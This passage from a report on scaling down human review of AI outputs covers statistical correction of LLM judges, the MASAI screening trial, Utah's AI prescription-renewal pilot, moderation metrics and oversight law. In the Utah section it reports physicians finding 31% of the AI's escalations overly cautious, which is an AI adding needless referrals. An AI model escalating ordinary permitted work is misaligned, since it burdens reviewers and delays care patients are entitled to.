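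Rogan and Gladen published this formula for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The paper estimates sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled, and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

The allowance can be large. If the judge's sensitivity in the example were 92% instead of 95%, the formula would give an accuracy of 96.8%, and at 98% it would give 88.2%. If 200 expert labels are split optimally between correct and wrong letters, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If experts instead labelled 200 random letters and the organisation ignored the judge, the margin would be 3.7 points.

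Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. According to their formula, when half the outputs are correct, a judge that recognises right and wrong outputs equally well must be right at least 85% of the time to improve the estimate's precision. That threshold rises to about 96% when 95% of the outputs are correct.

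Uncertainty about the judge's error rates also makes it harder to show that errors in the outputs are rare enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true error rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge rejects. Suppose the organisation wants to show that fewer than 10% of letters are wrong. If exactly 10% were wrong, the judge in the example would reject 11.5% of letters (0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 5%). It actually rejects 10% of 10,000 letters. If its error rates are known exactly, the cut-off is about 11.0%, so 10% is low enough. If the organisation has estimated those rates from 200 random letters, the cut-off falls to about 8.4%, and it can't claim that fewer than 10% of letters are wrong. In the paper's tests, every practical method did worse than one with perfect knowledge of the judge's error rates.

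### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It combines a judge's scores on many outputs with a small random sample that both the judge and experts have labelled:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled sample

For example, experts label 200 of 10,000 letters and accept 181 of them (90.5%). The judge passes 90% of the other 9,800 letters but only 88% of those 200, which suggests the sample happened to be harder than average. PPI adjusts for this and gives 90% + 90.5% − 88% = 92.5%.

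A full adjustment of 2 points relies too heavily on an imperfect judge. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts'. The best weight for the judge in the example is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 91.5%. If the judge is useless, the weight approaches zero and the estimate approaches the experts' pass rate.

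The gain depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. With *n* expert labels among *N* outputs, PPI++ is about as precise as

*n*/(1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

expert labels without a judge. In the example *ρ*² is one-third, so 200 labels do the work of 297, and the margin of error shrinks from 3.7 to 3.0 points.

Martinon and colleagues tested PPI on 568 expert-labelled conversations between users and AI agents. The experts had labelled 52.5% of the conversations unsafe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, labelled about 65.5% unsafe. The team repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the overall unsafe rate from the remaining 100 and the judge's verdicts.

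| Method | Width of the 90% confidence interval | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expert labels alone | 16.4 points | 100 |
| PPI++, random sample | 13.7 points | 143 |
| PPI++, more labels where the judge was unsure | 13.5 points | 148 |
| PPI++, stratified by type of application | 13.1 points | 157 |

The intervals in the table contained the true rate about as often as they should. The judge's scores alone gave a much narrower interval, 6.6 points wide, but it was centred on the wrong figure and contained the true rate far less often than it should have.

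*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which PPI multiplied the value of expert labels by about 1.5 when *ρ*² was 0.4 and by about 2.3 when it was 0.6. The gain was small when *ρ*² was below 0.2. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition and insists that they come from a random sample. The judge also mustn't be tuned on the labelled outputs, because it would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

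The correction can still be necessary when a judge agrees closely with experts. Arawjo shows this with invented scores for two versions of a program that comments on practice job interviews. One version wrote shorter and better feedback. The judge's scores were very close to human ones overall, but the judge favoured longer texts and found no difference between the versions. After correction with 15 human labels for each version, the better one came out 1.43 points ahead on a 25-point scale, compared with a true difference of 1.5. More scores of the same kind from the judge wouldn't have solved the problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that when judges compare pairs of answers, the comparisons alone can't separate quality from the judge's bias. It proposes either using a few trusted labels to test assumptions about the bias or redesigning the comparisons so that they can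 separate the two.

PPI is harder to apply to released outputs for two reasons. First, every released letter passed the verifier, so the verdict is the same for all of them and can't help predict which ones contain errors. The organisation needs the confidence score behind the verdict, or a second judge. Second, errors among released letters are rare, so a small sample may contain none. If the experts and the judge both pass all 200 letters in a sample, PPI treats the judge as perfect, even though 200 letters without an error rule out only an error rate above 1.5%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled cases, one where the judge passes a bad letter and one where it rejects a good one.

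### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

In the test on agent conversations, the gain was well below a factor of two. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even unlimited verdicts from it can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The proof covers every method that gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy from random expert labels and a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts.

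The proof has two steps. First, no unbiased method can multiply the value of expert labels by more than 1/(1 − *ρ*²), and PPI++ reaches this limit when verdicts are plentiful. Second, if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5. The multiplier is therefore at most 2.

For example, suppose a model produces 1,000 letters, of which 50 are wrong, and the judge also makes 50 mistakes. If it passes *k* wrong letters, its other 50 − *k* mistakes are correct letters that it rejects. It also rejects the remaining 50 − *k* wrong letters. So for any *k* below 50, half of the letters it rejects are correct.

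| Judge's 50 mistakes | Letters rejected | Wrong letters passed | Largest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are correct letters it rejects | 100 (50 wrong) | 0 | 1.9 |
| Half of each kind | 50 (25 wrong) | 25 | 1.3 |
| All are wrong letters it passes | 0 | 50 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the judge has narrowed the uncertainty to 100 letters, but experts still have to find out how many of those are wrong. The variance of a letter's label is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 before judging. Afterwards it is zero for 900 letters and 0.25 for the other 100, an average of 0.025, so the variance falls by a factor of 1.9. The judge in the last row passes every letter and saves no labels, although all three judges agree with the experts on 95% of letters.

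Dorner and colleagues then calculated the largest possible multiplier for real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they had leading models of the time judge other models' answers. The multiplier stayed below 2, often well below, except when the judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below 2 when GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, though it came close in some cases. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts raised the multiplier slightly. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, it was still below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is more accurate than the judge, and slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's.

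The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that for PPI, if the judge makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the model, the maximum multiplier is 2/*ε*. At best, a judge with half as many mistakes could cut the labels needed to a quarter, and one with a tenth as many could cut them to a twentieth. A judge can be this much more accurate when checking is much easier than doing the task, for instance when the judge has a patient's medication list and the drafting model did not. An organisation might also use an expensive judge to audit a cheap model.

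The theorem also doesn't cover stratified sampling or biased estimates. Dorner and colleagues found that adding PPI to stratified sampling rarely more than doubled the value of labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to reduce random error. They confine the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from the expert labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

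The theorem applies to estimating an average, so it doesn't limit how much a judge can help with individual outputs. The judge in the first row of the table reduces the number of expert labels needed for an audit by slightly less than half. If the organisation used the same judge to route letters, experts would have 90% fewer to review, because all 50 wrong letters are among the 100 it rejected. But the organisation would need an audit to learn that the other 900 letters contained no errors.

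### Watching for drift

An audit describes the system only at the time of the sample, and error rates can drift afterwards as patients, drugs or software change. Totals such as the verifier's flag rate take no extra work to monitor, but they can stay steady while errors increase. In the example at the start of this section, six times as many wrong letters went out while the number flagged stayed the same.

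A small monthly audit can reveal large increases in the error rate. Suppose experts check 100 released letters a month and investigate if they find four or more errors. At the original error rate of 1.2%, they would have a false alarm in about 3% of months, and a 30% chance of at least one a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, each audit has a 74% chance of detecting the increase. If the rate only doubles, the chance is about one in five.

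Auditors may want to adjust the sample as results arrive, for example by checking more heart letters after finding an error in one. Ordinary confidence intervals may then be wrong. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on PPI assumes that the choice of cases to label doesn't depend on earlier results, although some newer methods allow it to.

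A fixed set of expert labels can also produce misleading estimates. Suppose the judge's pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, while its sensitivity stays at 95% and its specificity at 70%. The correction formula gives an accuracy of 0.50/0.65, or 76.9%. PPI with the old labels would add the old 2.3-point gap between accuracy and pass rate, giving 82.3%. Lee and colleagues show that their formula stays accurate when only the share of correct outputs changes, whereas PPI needs labels from the current mix.

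That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change, which can happen when the organisation replaces the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
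|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Correction formula, same judge error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The correction formula made the raw scores worse, and its 95% confidence intervals wrongly ruled out any lead for Gemma. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The formula divides by this number, so a small value greatly magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ with separate labels identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler concludes that no estimate is very trustworthy when the judge is this poor.

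A better model can get a lower score from the same judge. Dorner and colleagues simulated better models by replacing some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers on MMLU with right ones. GPT-4, which had 84% accuracy on the exam, ranked these models in reverse order of quality because it marked right answers as wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A lower pass rate after an upgrade may therefore mean that the new model is more accurate than its judge, and only new expert labels can confirm this.

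Replacing the judge requires less new expert labelling than replacing the model, because the organisation can run the new judge on outputs that experts have already labelled, provided that those outputs came from the current model and still resemble current cases. If the judge is also the verifier that decides what to release, the labelled set needs both letters that the old verifier released and letters that it flagged, with each group weighted by its share of all letters, because an audit of released letters alone can't show how the new verifier treats the flagged ones.

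### Learning from later outcomes

Some errors show up without an audit, such as when a pharmacist queries a dose, a user wins an appeal against a moderator's decision, or a developer has to undo a code change. Later outcomes can also settle questions that experts can't answer at the time. The English breast-screening data used to test CoDoC included cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, some of which readers had missed on the original scans.

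Outcomes can arise from any released output, so they may expose an error too rare to appear in an audit sample of 299 letters. But an unknown share of errors never leads to a report. If recipients report one wrong letter in ten, the 100 wrong letters in the example produce about ten complaints. A drop to five could mean that the letters have improved or that recipients have become less likely to complain.

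An audit of older letters can help separate the two explanations. Suppose experts check 1,000 letters sent three months ago and find 12 wrong, and recipients have already complained about two of them. That suggests recipients report about one in six errors, although 12 letters are too few for a precise estimate. But a patient may have taken the wrong dose for those three months, so the organisation also needs to audit recent letters, while there is still time to correct them.

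## Deployments that measured how much review could be dropped

Audits estimate how many errors a system releases, but not how many of them a reviewer would have prevented. An organisation can learn that only by dropping a review for some cases, keeping it for others, and comparing the results. A Swedish breast-screening trial did this with the second radiologist's review. Utah's prescription pilot plans to drop physicians' prior approval in stages, and online platforms already remove some posts without prior human review.

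### One radiologist or two in Swedish breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program assessed each mammogram and sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

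Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Their main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This measure doesn't depend on whether radiologists agreed with the AI, because it includes tumours that both missed and doctors diagnosed later.

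The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
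| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested for *non-inferiority*, meaning that AI-supported screening is not worse than double reading by more than a chosen margin. The researchers set the margin at a 20% increase in the interval cancer rate, or about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women. The rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met its target.

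The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers in a trial of more than 100,000 women. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues offer these figures only as description.

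The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Most of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, about two-thirds of the way from 73.8% to 80.5%. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have surfaced at a later screening, some might never have caused symptoms, and some of the difference may be chance. Following the same women through further rounds would help separate these explanations.

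An interim analysis in 2023 found that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The maximum possible reduction was about 50%, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Leaving aside extra readings to settle disagreements, this means that radiologists read nearly nine in ten mammograms once instead of twice.

The trial tested triage and marks on the images together, so it can't separate their effects. Triage reduced the number of readings, but the marks may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers. Separating the two effects would require another group with triage but no marks, or with marks and two readers. A hospital that bought only the triage function couldn't assume that one radiologist without the marks would do as well as two.

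The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The experiments on automation bias described earlier suggest that less experienced readers might follow the AI's marks too closely. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

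### Screening with no human reader

When two people normally read each scan, a hospital can save more than half of the readings only by leaving some scans without a human reader. CoDoC, the router for medical images described earlier, needed a third of the usual readings when it sent doubtful scans to two readers. About two-thirds of the scans therefore had no human reader, and CoDoC found about as many cancers as ordinary double reading.

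These sensitivities can't be compared with MASAI's, because the English study followed women for 39 months, which gave it more time to find missed cancers. More importantly, CoDoC was tested on old records, so its output didn't affect any woman's care. MASAI tested a smaller reduction in review, but with real patients and radiologists who knew that their reading might be the only one.

Under MASAI's arrangement, one radiologist still reads each scan the AI rates low-risk. A hospital deciding whether to drop that reading can count the cancers she finds in those scans, which screening would miss without her. The count would be too low if she had stopped looking closely at low-risk scans. The hospital could check for this by planting scans with known cancers among them.

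### How Utah's refill system sends cases to physicians

Seven months after the Utah pilot launched, Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing every request, so the pilot has progressed less than its publicity suggests. It has so far produced evidence about whether to drop that review, but not about what happens once the review is dropped.

The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes how a request moves through the system:

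1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The AI reads the drug and dose from a photograph of an old label or pill bottle, then checks them against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the request to a physician.

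The AI must escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, there are signs that the drug may be causing complications, or the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send back any renewal. If the AI can't match the patient to the prescription, though, it gives the patient an email address for technical support.

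Some checks would remain after physicians stopped reviewing every case. A language model evaluates all conversations for quality and safety, and a pharmacist still fills each prescription. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI, but the agreement doesn't require them to repeat the medical assessment.

### When physicians may stop approving each renewal

Reports conflict on when physicians can stop approving renewals in advance. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, puts the threshold at 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients processed through the system, whatever drugs they take. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives 250 patients. The agreement is the better authority, although the director of the state office can amend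 these terms in writing.

A threshold of 250 for each drug class would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, because the list of eligible drugs has at least nine classes. Under the agreement, 250 patients spread evenly over nine classes would give about 28 in each. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 28, the error rate for that class could still be just under 10%. A rarely used class might have only a few patients.

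State officials say the system must show consistent safety before the first phase can end, even if it has reached 250 patients. The agreement lists measures for this, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark like the 98% agreement rate that Legion must exceed.

After the first phase, physicians review renewals only after release, and eventually only 5–10% of them. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter. This order makes sense if early reviews find the common faults, but a fault in how renewals of a rarely used drug are handled may not appear until physicians are reviewing only a sample.

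### What the first five months of data show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information before approving the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Per 100 requests, this gives:

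| AI's decision | Physician's judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6.5 |
| Escalated | Appropriate | 19.3 |
| Escalated | Overly cautious | 8.7 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the AI's miss and false-alarm rates, if the physicians' judgement is taken as correct. Out of every 100 requests, physicians thought about 26 were not ready for renewal, and the AI recommended renewing 6.5 of those, a miss rate of 25%. It escalated 8.7 of the roughly 74 that they thought were ready, a false-alarm rate of 12%. Fierce Healthcare describes the 69% and 31% as shares of clinical escalations, so the estimates would change somewhat if many escalations had other causes. A physician's request for a laboratory result also doesn't necessarily mean that the renewal was dangerous.

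When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate for 97% of the AI's recommendations, so the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. If only the recommendations that neither physician accepted count as errors, the miss rate drops from 25% to 10%.

But that calculation favours the AI. Second physicians reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, and a case counted as agreement if either physician accepted the recommendation. A fair check would also have second physicians review a random sample of the approved recommendations, since they might find errors there too. Even with the more generous calculation, agreement would not meet Legion's 98% standard.

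According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between physicians, but it doesn't show that either the AI or the physicians were right.

The physicians also judged each request on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's bleeding, the physician reviewing the conversation might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI recommended it. An independent physician could find such errors by interviewing a sample of patients from the beginning.

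Doctronic's own physicians supplied the reviews, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. In March 2026, Stanford Law School criticised the limited pre-launch evidence and the lack of any planned independent evaluation, though the state has since begun one. The company's proposal had relied on its own study, which also measured agreement but on a different task. In 500 urgent-care visits, its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases.

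About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

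If the third phase had the same escalation rate, physicians would review the 28 escalated requests in every 100 and sample four to seven of the other 72. Their caseload would fall by about two-thirds. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the requests it now escalates needlessly. This would save more reviews, but it would also release more requests that were not ready, unless the AI became better at distinguishing them from those that were.

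### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot. The board argued that a refill is a medical decision because a physician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the treatment still works, and whether the patient has side effects or takes an interacting drug. Without that assessment, patients could spend months or years on an outdated treatment. The board also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such programmes before they begin.

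The Utah Department of Commerce rejected the request a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The AI also had to make the same assessment as a physician, and could not prescribe controlled drugs or change a treatment. The officials' main argument, that a physician still reviewed every refill, holds only for the first phase.

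The two sides also disagree about what to compare the AI with. The board compares it with a physician who reassesses the patient, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) describes less thorough care in a memorandum. Covering clinicians often work through queues of refill requests without looking closely at recent results, and pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from dispensing history alone. Patients who can't get an appointment may stop taking their medicine. On this view, a system can help patients even if it is worse than a careful physician, as long as it is better than the care they would otherwise get.

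The memorandum agrees with the board, however, that Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has received, but not recent blood tests, new diagnoses or a doctor's reasons for changing treatment. Such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. An emergency doctor who lacks the patient's records can at least examine the patient, whereas the AI can only ask questions.

The office considered requiring patients to either give access to their full record or have a video appointment before renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one of these and record why any decline. A requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider.

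The office argued in part that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memorandum it proposed new laboratory requirements for several listed drugs. Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and another every six months. Before each refill, the AI would ask about bleeding, planned procedures and interacting medicines, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any of them. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and banning automatic renewal of short courses of steroids.

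These proposals followed public comments from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. They concern risks that a high agreement rate could hide, because the dangerous drugs may make up only a few of the requests.

### The pilot in late 2026

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. It also said that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. The American College of Physicians (2026) had written in June to urge the medical board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. In its slides for the board, the state lists an advisory group that includes clinicians and asks the board to help assess how the pilots are performing.

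The agreement's original 12-month term ended in late October 2026, with one extension of up to 12 months available on request. In early November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from its list. (The state's earlier slides mention one.)

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more medical pilots that Utah had approved by then. August AI renews prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness plans pelvic-floor therapy. Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams and gels to patients who had no earlier prescription. The phases of Nolla's pilot resemble Doctronic's but are shorter.

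| Stage of review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| After release, every decision | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly |
| Monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Nolla's pilot covers new prescriptions, but only for eight treatments that patients apply to the skin, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Less review can be justified when an error would do little harm, even if the AI has a harder decision to make than it would for a renewal.

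The state also gave experts more authority in the new pilots. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, even after reaching a set number of patients.

### What moderation figures measure

Content moderation software already removes many posts without human review, and a person may look at a removed post only if its author appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish reports on their use of automation, indicators of its accuracy and the outcomes of complaints. The same system can look very different depending on which of these figures is used.

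In a hypothetical example, a platform's software removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 10% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the correct ones, so reviewers receive 14,500 appeals. If they decide every appeal correctly, they restore 5,000 posts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals as a share of removals | 50,000 / 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 5,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
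| Reversals as a share of appeals | 5,000 / 14,500 | 34% |

Dividing reversals by removals gives an error rate for the software that is one-tenth of the true 5%, while dividing them by appeals gives one about seven times the true rate. The first figure would fall further if the platform made appealing more difficult. To estimate the true rate, the platform would need to audit a sample of all the automated removals.

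None of the three figures includes harmful posts that the software left up. If the software correctly removes a million harmful posts and misses another million, its removals contain no errors, but it has missed half of the harmful posts. A platform can lower the error rate of its removals by removing only the most obvious cases.

The share of decisions that a platform automates is also easy to misread. Software may make nine in ten removals, but that figure leaves out the posts it scanned and allowed, which may number in the billions. *Coverage*, as defined earlier, would include every post that the platform published without human review.

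### How the evidence compares

The four cases removed different amounts of review, and the people who ran them measured different things.

| Case | Review removed | Who supplied the data | What the data measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The second radiologist, for most women | The trial's researchers | Cancers found at screening or in the following two years |
| CoDoC with two readers | Every reader for about two-thirds of scans, in a simulation | Its developers, from past screening records | Cancers diagnosed within 39 months |
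| Doctronic | None in the first phase; later prior approval, then most per-case review | Doctronic's physicians, with an independent review under way | Physicians' agreement with the AI |
| Automated moderation | All human review, unless someone appeals | The platforms | Errors under the platform's rules, and reversals on appeal |

Only MASAI compared two forms of review on similar people at the same time and then tracked their outcomes. Instead measuring how often the AI agreed with radiologists could have been misleading, because if the AI correctly marked a cancer that a radiologist would have overlooked, that would count as a disagreement.

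An independent evaluator can correct some biases in company data, for example by choosing which cases to review, but asking more physicians whether they agree with the AI still measures only agreement. The outcomes measured in Utah could include drug reactions, hospital admissions and days without medicine. The state plans to track safety and whether patients take their medicine, but it can't tell from Doctronic's patients alone how they would have fared with an ordinary renewal. People who choose an AI service may be healthier than other patients or have fewer alternatives.

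Physicians stop approving renewals in advance at the end of the first phase, before most outcomes are measured. The state would therefore have to decide whether to drop prior approval based mainly on how often physicians agreed with the AI. It could get better evidence by randomly assigning patients in the second phase to review before or after release. Physicians would do the same number of reviews, and comparing outcomes between the two groups would show what harm prior approval prevents, although detecting rare harms would take far more than 1,000 patients.

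## What the law requires of human reviewers

Utah agreed its review stages with one company at a time. Most organisations instead work under general laws, which bring people into automated decisions in three main ways:

- *Oversight by design*: a person must be able to understand, override and stop the system.
- *Reserved decisions*: only a qualified person may make certain decisions, such as refusing to pay for a treatment.
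- *Review on request*: someone affected by an automated decision can demand that a person reconsider it.

### Oversight by design in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category covering certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

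Article 14 tells providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
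- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't require a professional licence or set a minimum time per case. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

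Neither article requires a person to review every output, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Since the Act specifies that check for only one use, the general rule probably doesn't require it for others. A router could therefore release most outputs without human review, as long as overseers could detect problems and intervene. But deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, which could require review of every case.

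It is much harder to say when oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for effectiveness, or for when overseers understand a system well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine providers' duty to enable awareness of automation bias. A provider can display a warning, but the deployer decides how long a reviewer has for each case. Awareness may not be enough anyway, given how often the AI-trained physicians described earlier followed planted errors.

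These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed the high-risk rules as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

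The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The same law weakened a separate duty on staff knowledge. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to support its development. The law did not change the competence requirement for overseers of high-risk systems.

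### Reserved decisions in health insurance

In the United States, health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

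The statute probably allows software to approve requests, since it doesn't expressly forbid this. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for licensed professionals, which could include approvals, but that sentence refers back to a rule that covers only refusals and changes.

The word "delay" is harder to apply to a router. Software that approves some requests at once and holds others for review arguably delays the care it holds. The statute doesn't address this directly, but it limits the wait. Insurers have five business days to decide an ordinary request once they have the information they need, and at most 72 hours for an urgent one. In the earlier backlog example, where the queue grew by 30 letters a day, the wait would pass five business days after about 40 days.

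SB 1120 also requires insurers to periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes, and to open it to inspection. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats these duties and the ban on automated refusals.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

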